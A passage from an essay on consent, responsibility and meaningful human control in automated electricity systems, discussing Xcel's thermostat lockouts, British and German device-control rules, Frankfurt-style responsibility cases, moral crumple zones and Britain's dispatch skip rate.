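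Xcel's vice president for customer solutions, Emmett Romine, replied that the scheme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the incentives. Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out.

Romine's defence resembles what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, which holds that a person who knowingly passed up a better outcome cannot complain about missing it. Scanlon rejects this view because it gives too much weight to the act of choosing and too little to the conditions under which people choose. He imagines a town that has to move hazardous waste and does everything it reasonably can to warn people, but three residents still breathe in the chemicals. One never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. Another hears them and climbs the fence out of curiosity. The third is told about the danger, forgets, and is exercising in his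 yard when the trucks pass.

For Scanlon, having had a choice matters more than having made one. The resident who forgot never decided to take a risk, yet Scanlon holds him as responsible as the one who climbed the fence, because the town had given both of them a choice under good conditions. The town failed to give the man on his walk any choice, although it may have done enough for him in another sense, since reaching him would have cost too much.

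On this account, Talarico's ignorance of the lockout clause does not settle the matter. If Xcel had told customers plainly that it could lock their thermostats in an emergency, he would be in the position of the man who forgot. The evidence on how plainly it told them is mixed. Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for the same scheme in Minnesota distinguish "Voluntary Events", which customers may leave at any time, from "Mandatory Events", which they may not. Xcel could call a mandatory event only after an official alert that it could no longer meet its customers' expected demand. The terms explain this in their third section, so customers who read that far would have known it. Colorado's terms may have differed.

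On an undated sign-up page for AC Rewards, which covers Colorado, however, Xcel Energy promises customers "complete control" and the right to "opt out of any event, any time", with no exception for emergencies. If customers saw something similar before August 2022, they had learned from both the advertising and six years of experience that they could always override an event. A reasonable person could easily have missed the exception, so the condition of understanding was met only weakly at best.

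Some of the people affected may have had no choice at all. In a follow-up report by Denver7, Thomas Nunley said he had never joined the scheme or received any reward, but Xcel had locked his thermostat anyway. Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley paid $99 for a repair visit before she realised that nothing was broken. She was not in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older scheme that turns air conditioners off and on. These are customers' accounts, and Xcel maintained that everyone in its schemes had signed up voluntarily. Romine agreed that the company should communicate better.

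On 7 August 2025, during another hot spell, Xcel activated both AC Rewards and Saver's Switch and warned that the next step could be controlled outages of up to an hour, rotating between areas (Xcel Energy, 2025). In *Electricity Demand Response*, O'Connor (2026) told Colorado's legislators that the company again projected a shortage of generating capacity for the summer of 2026, partly because of trouble at its power plants. Xcel's plan included better management of the thermostats in AC Rewards, according to CBS News' *Xcel Energy requests extra $100 million to meet Colorado's summer energy demands*. In August 2026, AC Rewards stopped a Colorado woman from setting her thermostat below 79°F, as reported in KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026).

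### Britain: a default that owners can override

The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 cover new charge points sold for homes and workplaces in England, Scotland and Wales, and took effect for most purposes on 30 June 2022. Each charge point must come with default charging hours outside the peak, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners must be able to accept, change or remove these hours when they first use the charge point, and they can change or remove them later. They can also override the default for a single charge, so someone who comes home at 6 p.m. with an empty battery and has to leave again at 8 can start charging at once.

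If everyone accepts the default, thousands of cars start charging at 10 p.m. The regulations therefore also require a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes. Without the delay, 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each would raise demand by 7 megawatts in an instant. Spreading the starts over ten minutes limits the rise to about 12 kilowatts a second, which controllers at power plants can follow far more easily. Owners can cancel the delay too.

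This arrangement meets all four conditions fairly well. Its weak point is that many owners may accept the default without thinking about it. They lose little by doing so, because they can change their minds on any evening. Refusing may still cost them money if their electricity tariff is higher at peak times.

### Germany: a limit that owners cannot refuse

Under Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act, as the Federal Network Agency has applied it since 1 January 2024, a distribution system operator may reduce the power of certain household devices if a local line or transformer is about to be overloaded. The rule covers new heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kilowatts from the grid. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts, or 40% of rated power for large heat pumps. The rest of the home's electricity is unaffected.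 In exchange, the operator may no longer refuse or delay connecting such a device because the grid is too weak.

The owner also pays lower grid fees. One option is a flat reduction, which the agency put at €110 to €190 a year depending on the area. Another is a 60% cut in the grid fee for each kilowatt-hour the device uses. Since April 2025, owners who take the flat reduction can also choose grid fees that vary with the time of day.

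Suppose a car needs 30 kilowatt-hours and its charger supplies 11 kilowatts. Charging normally takes about 2 hours and 45 minutes. If the company limits the charger to 4.2 kilowatts for the first two hours, the car receives 8.4 kilowatt-hours and needs another two hours for the rest. A driver who plugs in at 6 p.m. has a full charge at about 10 p.m. instead of 8:45, a delay few people would notice before morning.

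Owners with several devices can connect them to an energy manager and decide for themselves how to divide the power. For two ordinary devices, the guaranteed minimum is:

4.2 + (0.8 × 4.2) = 7.56 kilowatts

A family could use most of the grid power allowed under the limit for the heat pump on a cold evening and charge the car later. They can also use power from their own solar panels, because the limit applies only to what they draw from the grid.

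But they cannot refuse the limit itself. An owner who wants a new 11-kilowatt charger has to accept it and gets the reduced fee as compensation. Devices installed before 2024 without a control agreement are exempt unless their owners opt in. Under a transitional rule that lasts until the end of 2028, companies that cannot yet measure the load on their local lines may also limit devices as a precaution for up to two hours a day. Remote control requires a smart meter and a control unit, which many German homes still lacked in 2025.

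| Condition | Colorado, 30 August 2022 | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | Customers could decline to join; on the day they had none | Owners can keep, change or remove the default hours, or charge at once | None for a new large device, apart from the type of fee reduction |
| Understanding | Doubtful | The charge point presents the default hours at first use | The guaranteed minimum is a published figure, though buyers may not know it |
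| Cost of refusing | Before joining, the loss of the payments; on the day, refusal was impossible | Possibly a higher electricity price | Doing without the device, or buying a smaller one |
| Effect on the outcome | None on the day | Immediate | The household can divide the guaranteed power between devices but cannot lift the limit |

Colorado's customers had more choice about taking part than Germany's, but the German rule protects participants better. A German owner knows in advance how much power will remain and can plan around it, while a household in Colorado could not tell how hot the house would get. On Scanlon's account, choice is only one of the things that make an arrangement acceptable to those it affects, so a rule that nobody chose can be easier to justify than a contract that people signed without understanding it.

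### Can consent at sign-up replace an override?

People often give up a later choice in return for something else. A traveller who buys a cheap non-refundable ticket gives up the option to cancel for a refund, and few people think the railway owes them one anyway. Scanlon notes that people can value being able to choose whether to have a choice. Banning every contract that doesn't let customers override the grid's control would take that choice away from those who would rather have the money.

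But the traveller knows they can lose no more than the price of the ticket. Someone who ticks a box in March does not know whether the lockout will come on a mild afternoon when the house is empty or on the hottest day of the year when a sick baby is at home. A choice has instrumental value because it predicts what the person will want when the outcome arrives, and a choice made five months earlier predicts that poorly.

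Consent at sign-up also comes from one person, but the heat affects everyone in the house. Talarico, for example, was at his partner's home. Children, guests and tenants may never have seen the terms, but any of them could press an override button.

The main objection to an override is that too many people might use it at once. South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy in 2019 whether all customers could opt out of AC Rewards at the same time. The company confirmed in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could in ordinary events but not in mandatory ones, which the regional grid operator could require. The regulator also asked why customers should receive a rebate if they could opt out. The company replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them. Neither answer gives an override rate, though the strength of the objection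 depends on it.

Suppose a power company is 20 megawatts short on a hot afternoon and has 22,000 homes in its thermostat scheme. Raising their thermostats saves 1 kilowatt per home, or 22 megawatts in total, which is just enough. If half the homes override the change, the scheme saves only 11 megawatts, and the company has to cover the remaining 9 by disconnecting homes. Disconnecting a home saves 3 kilowatts, so 3,000 homes lose power. Most of them have never been paid by the scheme, and they lose their refrigerators, lights and medical equipment as well as their air conditioning.

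A household that overrides the grid's control of its device restores its own comfort and adds 1 kilowatt to a shortage of 20,000. The override therefore seems harmless to that household, whatever its neighbours do. More households have a reason to override on hotter days, so the scheme may fail when the grid needs it most.

The objection shows that people who take money for helping in an emergency cannot also demand an unlimited right to withdraw in one, but it does not justify a lock without exceptions. In the example, the scheme has 2 megawatts to spare, so 2,000 homes, or 9%, could override without causing an outage, which would leave room for people with a medical need. A company could widen the margin by enrolling more homes. If it expected 30% to override, it would need about 28,600 homes to be sure of 20 megawatts, since 70% of 28,600 is roughly 20,000. It should not estimate that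 percentage from mild days.

Payments could deter some overrides without locking the devices. If the company paid $10 to each household that stayed in for a whole event and nothing to those that left, people could still refuse, but they would lose the $10. That amount means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so poorer families would sit in the heat more often, which is the kind of pressure that worries Hatzakis and colleagues. A fixed number of free overrides each summer would treat rich and poor households more equally, though it would help the grid less if everyone saved theirs for the hottest day.

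So consent at sign-up can replace an override in an emergency, but only if customers know roughly what they are agreeing to and the possible loss is limited. For AC Rewards, that would mean stating the exception next to the promise of control, setting a maximum indoor temperature and duration, and letting people opt out when their health is at risk. Customers should also be able to leave the scheme without much expense. Under the Minnesota terms, those who received a free thermostat could be charged for the device and its installation if they left within two years.

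The case for relying on consent alone, with no override, is much weaker for routine adjustments. Xcel made 35 of them in Colorado and let customers override them. If too many customers do so on an ordinary hot day, the company usually has time to buy power elsewhere or start another plant.

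## Control and responsibility when the operator cannot act otherwise

A control room operator who cannot override a program risks being blamed for what it does, because the operator's name is on the shift log, whereas a household that cannot override its thermostat may just have an uncomfortable afternoon. Most people would call the blame unfair if the operator could not have prevented the outcome. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether it is unfair, and the answer affects what kind of control over a grid program is worth asking for.

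### Frankfurt's case against a familiar excuse

People who say "I had no choice" are appealing to the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) called this the principle of alternate possibilities in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In this debate, a responsible person is someone others can fittingly praise, blame, thank or resent.

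The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out several arguments for the principle. In one example, Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth. If Maggie blames him, he can ask what he should have done instead, and if she has no answer, her blame seems misplaced. A related argument rests on the premise that nobody ought to do the impossible. If blaming people implies that they ought to have acted differently, then they deserve blame only if they could have done so. This argument covers only blame, since people who deserve praise have already done what they ought.

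Frankfurt thought the principle was false. He began with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his reasons and obeys, he acts because of the threat and is not responsible. But if he acts purely on his earlier decision, he seems just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though he would otherwise have given in to the threat.

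A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. In the new version, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene, so he watches Jones and does nothing unless Jones is about to decide otherwise. He would then force the decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but this had no influence on what he did, so Frankfurt concluded that it could not excuse him. Frankfurt added in a footnote that a programmed machine could take Black's place.

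Frankfurt suggested instead that a person is not responsible for an action if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

### A refusal that would not have worked

Frankfurt's machine is easy to imagine in a control room. Suppose a program recommends relieving an overloaded line by shifting 300 megawatts of output between plants. Eva, the operator, checks the sensor, simulates the change and compares it with the alternative, which depends on a suspect switch. She approves the recommendation. She does not know that, because of a faulty update, the program would have carried out the plan even if she had pressed "reject".

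The plan puts more load on a transformer that was due for repair, and the transformer fails. Eva's screen showed a notice about the repair, but she overlooked it. She can hardly excuse herself by pointing to the dead button, because she did not know about it and it played no part in her decision.

Omar, on the next shift, has discovered that the reject button does not work. He reads a similar notice, sees that the new recommendation is bad, and approves it only because rejecting it would change nothing. Frankfurt's revised principle would therefore excuse him for the plan, though perhaps not for failing to tell anyone about the button.

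The log records "approved" for both Eva and Omar, so an investigator who has only the log cannot tell their cases apart. Frankfurt admitted that it can be very difficult to know which of two possible motives moved a person.

Eva's case is weaker than Frankfurt's in one respect. Black would have changed Jones's decision, but the program would only have ignored Eva's. She is closer to the man in John Locke's example who wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays, unaware that the door is locked. He could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried to, just as Eva could have decided to reject the plan. A defender of the principle of alternate possibilities can therefore hold her responsible for her decision but not for the outcome, because only the decision had an alternative.

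Frankfurt's own case is still in dispute. Some critics argue that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom", because he could at least have failed to perform the action on his own. Others point out that Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, an earlier cause has fixed it, and people who think such causes remove responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still decide otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have responded with cases that need no sign.

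Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's argument even though they share his broader position, compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fix everything they do. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, argues that stories like Frankfurt's should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view.

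Eva's case avoids the problem of the sign because the program responds to her button and doesn't have to predict her decision. Her example proves less about free will than Frankfurt's was meant to, but it is closer to what could go wrong in a control room.

### Guidance control and regulative control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), the philosopher John Martin Fischer agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. He and Mark Ravizza later restated the point by distinguishing two kinds of control. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right. The instructor lets her, but would have taken over and turned right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control because her steering makes the car go right, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else.

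Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is the kind of control that responsibility requires. On their view, Eva could be responsible for the broken transformer as well as for her decision, because the program shifted the output when she approved it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains the two conditions for guidance control. One is that the process behind the action must respond to reasons. In a fairly broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic who cannot go into the street to rescue someone fails this condition, because the phobia would stop them however good the reason was.

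The process must also be the person's own, which means that they have taken responsibility for it. They believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those decisions. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose to use a random process.

Eva meets both conditions. If her simulation had shown a new overload, she would have pressed "reject". Tom, a third operator, has a working reject button, but he approves every recommendation within two seconds and would have approved one that disconnected a hospital.

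| | Refusing would change the outcome | Refusing would change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator weighs the reasons | Guidance and regulative control | Guidance control only (Eva) |
| The operator approves whatever appears | Regulative control only (Tom) | Neither |

Tom may still be responsible, in the same way as the person who tosses a coin, because he let the habit form. That depends on his workload. If the program makes 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, he has 72 seconds for each, and the company that set this pace contributed more to his habit than he did.

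### From guidance control to meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 demanded such control in 2013, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed account of what it meant. They argue that having a person present is not enough if that person only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions affect the outcome may not understand what the machine can do. It would be unfair to hold people legally responsible when they lacked the necessary knowledge or opportunity, and courts might not do so.

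They extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory from a person's mind to the person and the machine together. A program that issues dispatch instructions then counts as part of the process by which people act, and the whole process must meet two conditions.

*Tracking* adapts the condition about responding to reasons. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. The test, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but it did well only because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have answered "wolf" if shown a husky in snow.

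*Tracing* adapts the condition about ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it might have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but expect commanders to make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control.

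A system that meets both conditions can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable.

### Applying the conditions to automatic dispatch

Suppose a program adjusts the output of power plants every 15 minutes without asking anyone. One of the plants is a hydroelectric dam. When it starts up, the river below rises within minutes, which is dangerous for people swimming there. The company has therefore programmed it never to start the dam on summer weekends. (The example is invented.)

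The program passes the test for tracking if it would leave the dam off when people are in the river and use it when they are not. On a hot Wednesday in September, it starts the dam with forty people in the water. On a rainy Saturday in July, it leaves cheap power unused while the river is empty. It fails the test because it tracks the calendar instead of whether people are in the river, much as the photograph program tracked snow.

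A camera that detects people near the water would help. So would a fence, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes for self-driving cars. They expect a reasonable threshold of reliability, not perfection.

Tracing could fail in the same way as with the weapon. The supplier's engineers know about the crude calendar rule but assume the control room monitors the river. The control room staff know they would be answerable for a drowning but assume the program detects swimmers. To prevent this, the company trains Ines, its head of dispatch, in the program's limits and makes her answerable for its effects.

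With the camera, the fence and Ines in place, the program could meet both conditions, and it would still meet them if the company removed every button from the control room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system does not always have to track the operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. The dispatch would therefore be under meaningful human control even though the person on shift could not deviate from it.

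Niet and colleagues demand that system operators be able to deviate even from a fully automated path. This is a demand for regulative control, at least for the company, whereas meaningful human control is based on guidance control. A grid can have either one without the other. If the company installed a large stop button but kept the calendar rule and never trained Ines, it would meet Niet and colleagues' demand but fail both of the other conditions.

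*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023), co-written by one of the two philosophers behind the theory of meaningful control, treats autonomy as a value in its own right. The chapter distinguishes making one's own driving decisions, which favours leaving some of the driving to people, from the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, some benefits of which only full automation can bring. An operator's ability to deviate could likewise be worth protecting even if meaningful control does not require it.

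Other accounts of meaningful control do include the ability to intervene. Battaglia describes three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini assign to people who control weapons: intervening to prevent or limit harm from malfunctions, making it possible to say who is responsible, and ensuring that humans make the decisions about life, physical integrity and property. Ines can help with the second role from her office on weekdays, but if the camera breaks on a Saturday, someone on shift has to be able to stop the dam.

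### Control by limits set in advance

Ines controls the program mostly through decisions she makes beforehand. In the debate about weapons, Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and means of attack can keep sufficient control through these earlier decisions, even when nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and ahead of time. But they deny that existing procedures guarantee such control, because commanders may not understand a new weapon or may not feel responsible for what it does.

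Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes a fuller case for control through limits set in advance, using the example of an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. The weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and use it in farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. In Wood's view, people can exercise control by setting the rules the weapon follows, without taking part in each firing.

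Engineers already control automatic load shedding this way. For the dispatch program, Ines could list the plants it may use, cap the change in output per quarter hour and require two independent meters to agree before a large change. She could also have the program shut down if its data stop arriving.

Wood rejects the tracking condition. Consider the case of a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to how warm its owner feels. The owner is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a visitor is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat fails to track the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood says it is still under the owner's control, and that the owner is at fault for forgetting the visitor. By this reasoning, the dam was under control on that Wednesday in September, and Ines was at fault for not thinking of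 warm weekdays. Wood's view identifies someone who made a mistake, but the tracking test is more useful to a designer because it reveals what the program is responding to before anyone gets hurt.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. People can offload their will to a tool that recommends decisions even when they make every final choice, because they tend to defer to a recommendation, especially if they see it before they have formed a view. On Wood's account, if Tom defers to his recommendation tool in this way, he has less control than Ines, whose program acts by itself within limits she chose carefully. The ten-level scale of automation would rank Tom's control above hers. Wood's ranking depends on how people use the tool, and Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent the offloading.

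The main difficulty with prior limits is that people cannot set them for dangers they have not imagined. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that a designer could know every relevant detail in advance only if the universe were calculable and time were infinite. Tracing has the same difficulty, because nobody can understand in advance an effect that nobody has thought of. Kuilman concludes that norms have to assign responsibility, since it cannot be settled by asking who knew or caused what. Designers should also let people contest a system's assumptions about what is relevant throughout its working life.

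Suppose a storm delays a canoe race below the dam from Sunday to Tuesday. The camera faces the beach, so it doesn't show the boats. The control room operator hears on the radio that the race is about to start and is the only person who knows this crucial fact, but can't act on it because Ines is on a plane and the company has removed the buttons.

Wood would answer that no tool gives its user full control over the outcome. The wind can move a bullet after the shot, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be certain that there are no civilians inside. That is true, but a dispatch program may run for months, whereas a grenade is out of the soldier's hands for only a few seconds. The company could also have kept a stop button, which is not possible with a thrown grenade. Wood partly allows for these differences by asking for narrow limits on where and how long a system operates,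 and by excluding systems that keep learning after deployment.

Some limits also require less foresight. The calendar rule protects only against the danger its designers had in mind, but a cap on changes in output also reduces harm from causes nobody foresaw. If faulty meters report a shortage of 600 megawatts on a balanced grid, a program without a cap adds all 600. With a cap of 200 megawatts per quarter hour, it adds 200, and the staff can see the frequency rising before the next step. But if a plant really has failed, the same cap leaves 400 megawatts to find elsewhere, so someone still has to tell a real shortage from a faulty meter.

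### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure. Elish coined the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

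One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training, procedures and control room design. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot be used to estimate how often operators take undeserved blame.

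The simplest excuse for staff is that they could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt's argument removes that excuse only for people like Eva, who had the information and the time to judge the plan, so it does not help a company shift the blame to staff who lacked either. The operators at Three Mile Island, who had a misleading panel, did not need the excuse because they could point out that their employer and its suppliers had not given them the means to judge.

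An override that nobody can use in time makes an operator's position worse because it makes the operator easier to blame. In the earlier case, the veto period was two minutes and the diagnosis took four. Without the veto, an investigator who wanted to know why the program had caused damage would have to question Ines and the supplier, but the veto lets the investigator turn to the operator instead. If the operator asks, as Trent asked Maggie, "What would you have had me do?", the investigator can answer that the operator had a veto button to press.

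This is a poor answer. Suppose one in 1,000 of the program's actions is harmful, and the operator cannot tell which one within two minutes. To be sure of stopping it, the operator would have to veto all 1,000, including 999 useful ones, and no company would tolerate that. A fair investigator would ask what rule the operator should have followed for using the button, and would find no workable one that would have caught the harmful action. The exception is an operator who already had grounds for suspicion, such as the technician's call.

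Because of such exceptions, the company should probably keep the button, but it can protect the operator from undeserved blame for how it is used. The log could record how long the operator had to judge each action. The company could also state in writing that whoever set the period at two minutes is responsible for harm that nobody could have diagnosed in that time.

Operators also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who is locked into an aircraft's automatic systems and cannot avoid a collision. If he could have made this check and failed to, he may be responsible for the accident. If he made reasonable checks and relied on engineers who had been careless, the engineers are responsible. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A control room operator can fulfil this duty by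 trying the veto in a drill and, if the two minutes prove too short, reporting it.

### Blame for deviating and blame for following

Operators who have enough time must still decide whether to trust the program or their own judgment, and the blame may differ depending on which mistake they make. An operator who follows a bad recommendation can share the blame with the supplier and the managers who bought the program, but one who replaces a good recommendation with something worse takes the blame alone, with the better plan recorded in the log.

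A short calculation shows how this could affect decisions. Let p be the probability, in the operator's own judgement, that the program is wrong and the operator's alternative is right. Otherwise the program is right and the alternative is wrong. Let F be the blame for following wrongly and D the blame for deviating wrongly. An operator who wants to avoid blame will deviate only if

p × F > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + F)

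If wrongly following the program and wrongly deviating from it bring equal blame, an operator who wants to minimize expected blame deviates whenever the program is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly deviating brings twice the blame, the operator deviates only when the probability that the program is wrong exceeds two thirds. An operator who is 60% sure that the program is wrong will then follow it, because the expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for deviating. If both mistakes do equal damage to the grid, following is the worse choice for everyone else. A company that demands written reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one encourages operators to follow recommendations they think are probably wrong.

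The moral crumple zone can instead push operators toward rejecting plans. If they take all the blame for approving a bad plan, and that blame is twice what they would get for rejecting a good one, they will reject any plan they think has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Only the ratio between the two penalties affects this threshold, so a company that doubles both makes its staff more anxious without changing when they reject a plan.

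Blaming an operator more harshly for overruling a program because it is right 95% of the time counts the program's record twice. A manager could argue that, given this record, anyone who overrules the program needs a good reason, but a competent operator has already taken the record into account. An operator who estimates a 60% chance of error after a technician's call started from the 5% chance implied by the record.

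On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility depends on how the person reached the decision. Two operators who weighed the same evidence with equal care should therefore be treated the same if things go wrong, whether or not they followed the program. This is difficult after an accident, because reviewers who know the outcome can easily mistake bad luck for carelessness. A company could show reviewers only what was on the operator's screen at the time, and tell them the outcome after they have judged the decision.

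## What happens when operators deviate: dispatch records, experiments and blackouts

Operators have a reason to follow a program if they expect more blame for overruling it than for following it. It is hard to find out whether they overrule it anyway, and whether the grid is better off when they do. A useful record would show what the program recommended, what the operator did instead and why. Britain publishes a measure of how often its control room passes over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one, which comes fairly close.

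### Britain's skip rate

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's electricity system. It balances supply and demand close to real time through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Owners of power plants, batteries and other units state the prices at which they would raise or lower their output. Control room operators, advised by software, choose which units to instruct. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a skip occurs when operators send an instruction at a higher price than a possible alternative.

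NESO calculates the skip rate for every five-minute period, separately for increases and decreases in output:

1. It adds up the energy that the control room bought to correct the imbalance.
2. It removes units that the control room could not have used, such as plants that need more than half an hour's notice, and actions taken for another purpose, such as relieving a congested line.
3. It ranks the remaining units by price and marks the cheapest ones that would have supplied the same amount.
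4. It divides the marked energy that the control room did not use by all the marked energy.

In NESO's example, eleven units offer 1 megawatt-hour each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The control room needs 5 megawatt-hours and uses units 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It skipped units 3 and 4, two of the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

Step 2 can greatly affect the rate. Suppose unit 3 was holding back some capacity to respond to changes in frequency, and the control room had turned up one of the more expensive units to prepare it for the same job. NESO's latest method excludes both units. The need then falls to 4 megawatt-hours, only unit 4 counts as skipped, and the rate is 25%, although the control room did nothing differently.

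Battery owners had pressed for such a measure. In 2024, leading developers claimed in an open letter that the control room was ignoring batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The skip rate has fallen since. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, gives the figures for all technologies, and NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* gives monthly figures for batteries.

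| Units | Earlier skip rate | Later skip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 43% (January 2025) | 32% (December 2025) | Dyke |
| Batteries | 47% (January 2025) | 42% (December 2025) | NESO |
| Batteries | 49% (January to June 2025) | 38% (January to June 2026) | ESS News |
| Pumped storage | 59% (January to June 2025) | 49% (January to June 2026) | ESS News |

The half-year averages show the trend for batteries better, because they cover the same season in both years and depend less on any single month.

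NESO also estimated that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of its spending on balancing energy in this market. It calculated this by comparing the price of the units it used with the price of the cheapest ones available. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the analysis for the first nine months and concluded that the figure is probably too high, because the method treats each period separately and assumes perfect foresight.

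An invented example shows how large that error can be. At 4 p.m. a battery has 50 megawatt-hours left and offers them at £80 each, while a gas plant asks £90. The operator expects gas to cost £200 at 6 p.m. and wants to keep the battery for then:

- Using the battery first costs (50 × £80) + (50 × £200) = £14,000.
- Using the gas plant first costs (50 × £90) + (50 × £80) = £8,500.

The operator who holds the battery back for later saves £5,500, but NESO's method records a skip at 4 p.m. and a cost of 50 × £10 = £500. NESO confirms that passing over a battery because its energy may be needed later still counts as a skip. When its analysts assumed that a battery could charge and discharge only once a day, the estimated cost of skips fell by about a quarter.

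### Why a skip is not the same as an override

A skip is not always an override, and it is not always a mistake. Four cases are possible:

| | The operator uses the cheapest available unit | The operator uses a dearer unit |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows the software's advice** | No skip | Skip |
| **The operator departs from the advice** | No skip | Skip |

NESO's figures distinguish between the columns. Anyone who wants to know about human deviation has to distinguish between the rows.

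An operator can easily skip a cheaper unit by following the software's advice. NESO sorts units into zones, such as north, south, wind, batteries and pumped storage, partly to keep the workload manageable, and its software sets a target for each zone. If the southern zone's target is 100 megawatts while a cheaper battery is idle in the battery zone, an operator who meets both targets has still skipped the battery. In January 2026, NESO listed this as one of two explanations with a strong link to skips. The other was the need to keep some units ready to respond to frequency.

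Operators may also have no advice to override. NESO's *Answers to your questions* explains that until October 2024 the software gave no usable target for the battery zone, so control room operators estimated one by hand. We can learn something about their workload and arithmetic from the batteries they skipped in those years, but nothing about their willingness to contradict a program.

NESO found weaker links between skips and several other possible causes, including wind forecast errors and actions to create spare capacity. It rejected others, such as large swings in frequency. It was still studying whether the dispatch software itself was causing skips, as well as "individual operator decision making", the explanation most relevant to human discretion. NESO calls a correlation "strong" if it is above 0.7, but even a strong correlation does not show that one thing causes the other.

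NESO's list for later study also includes the time it takes to send instructions. Instructing many small units by hand takes longer than instructing a few large ones, so an operator who needs 500 megawatts quickly might call one gas plant instead of ten batteries. Dyke reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. At that pace, operators may skip some units because they only have time to use a few options.

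The skip rate has fallen since January 2025, but NESO introduced more automation, more staff and better information together, and the published figures cannot separate their effects. The fall therefore does not show that operators were wrong and software corrected them. NESO's new dispatch platform can instruct many units at once, and Dyke says the volume of battery dispatch has risen more than tenfold since the platform went live in December 2023. NESO also added a full-time battery dispatcher to every shift and gave the control room a tool that shows which units to instruct next to avoid skips.

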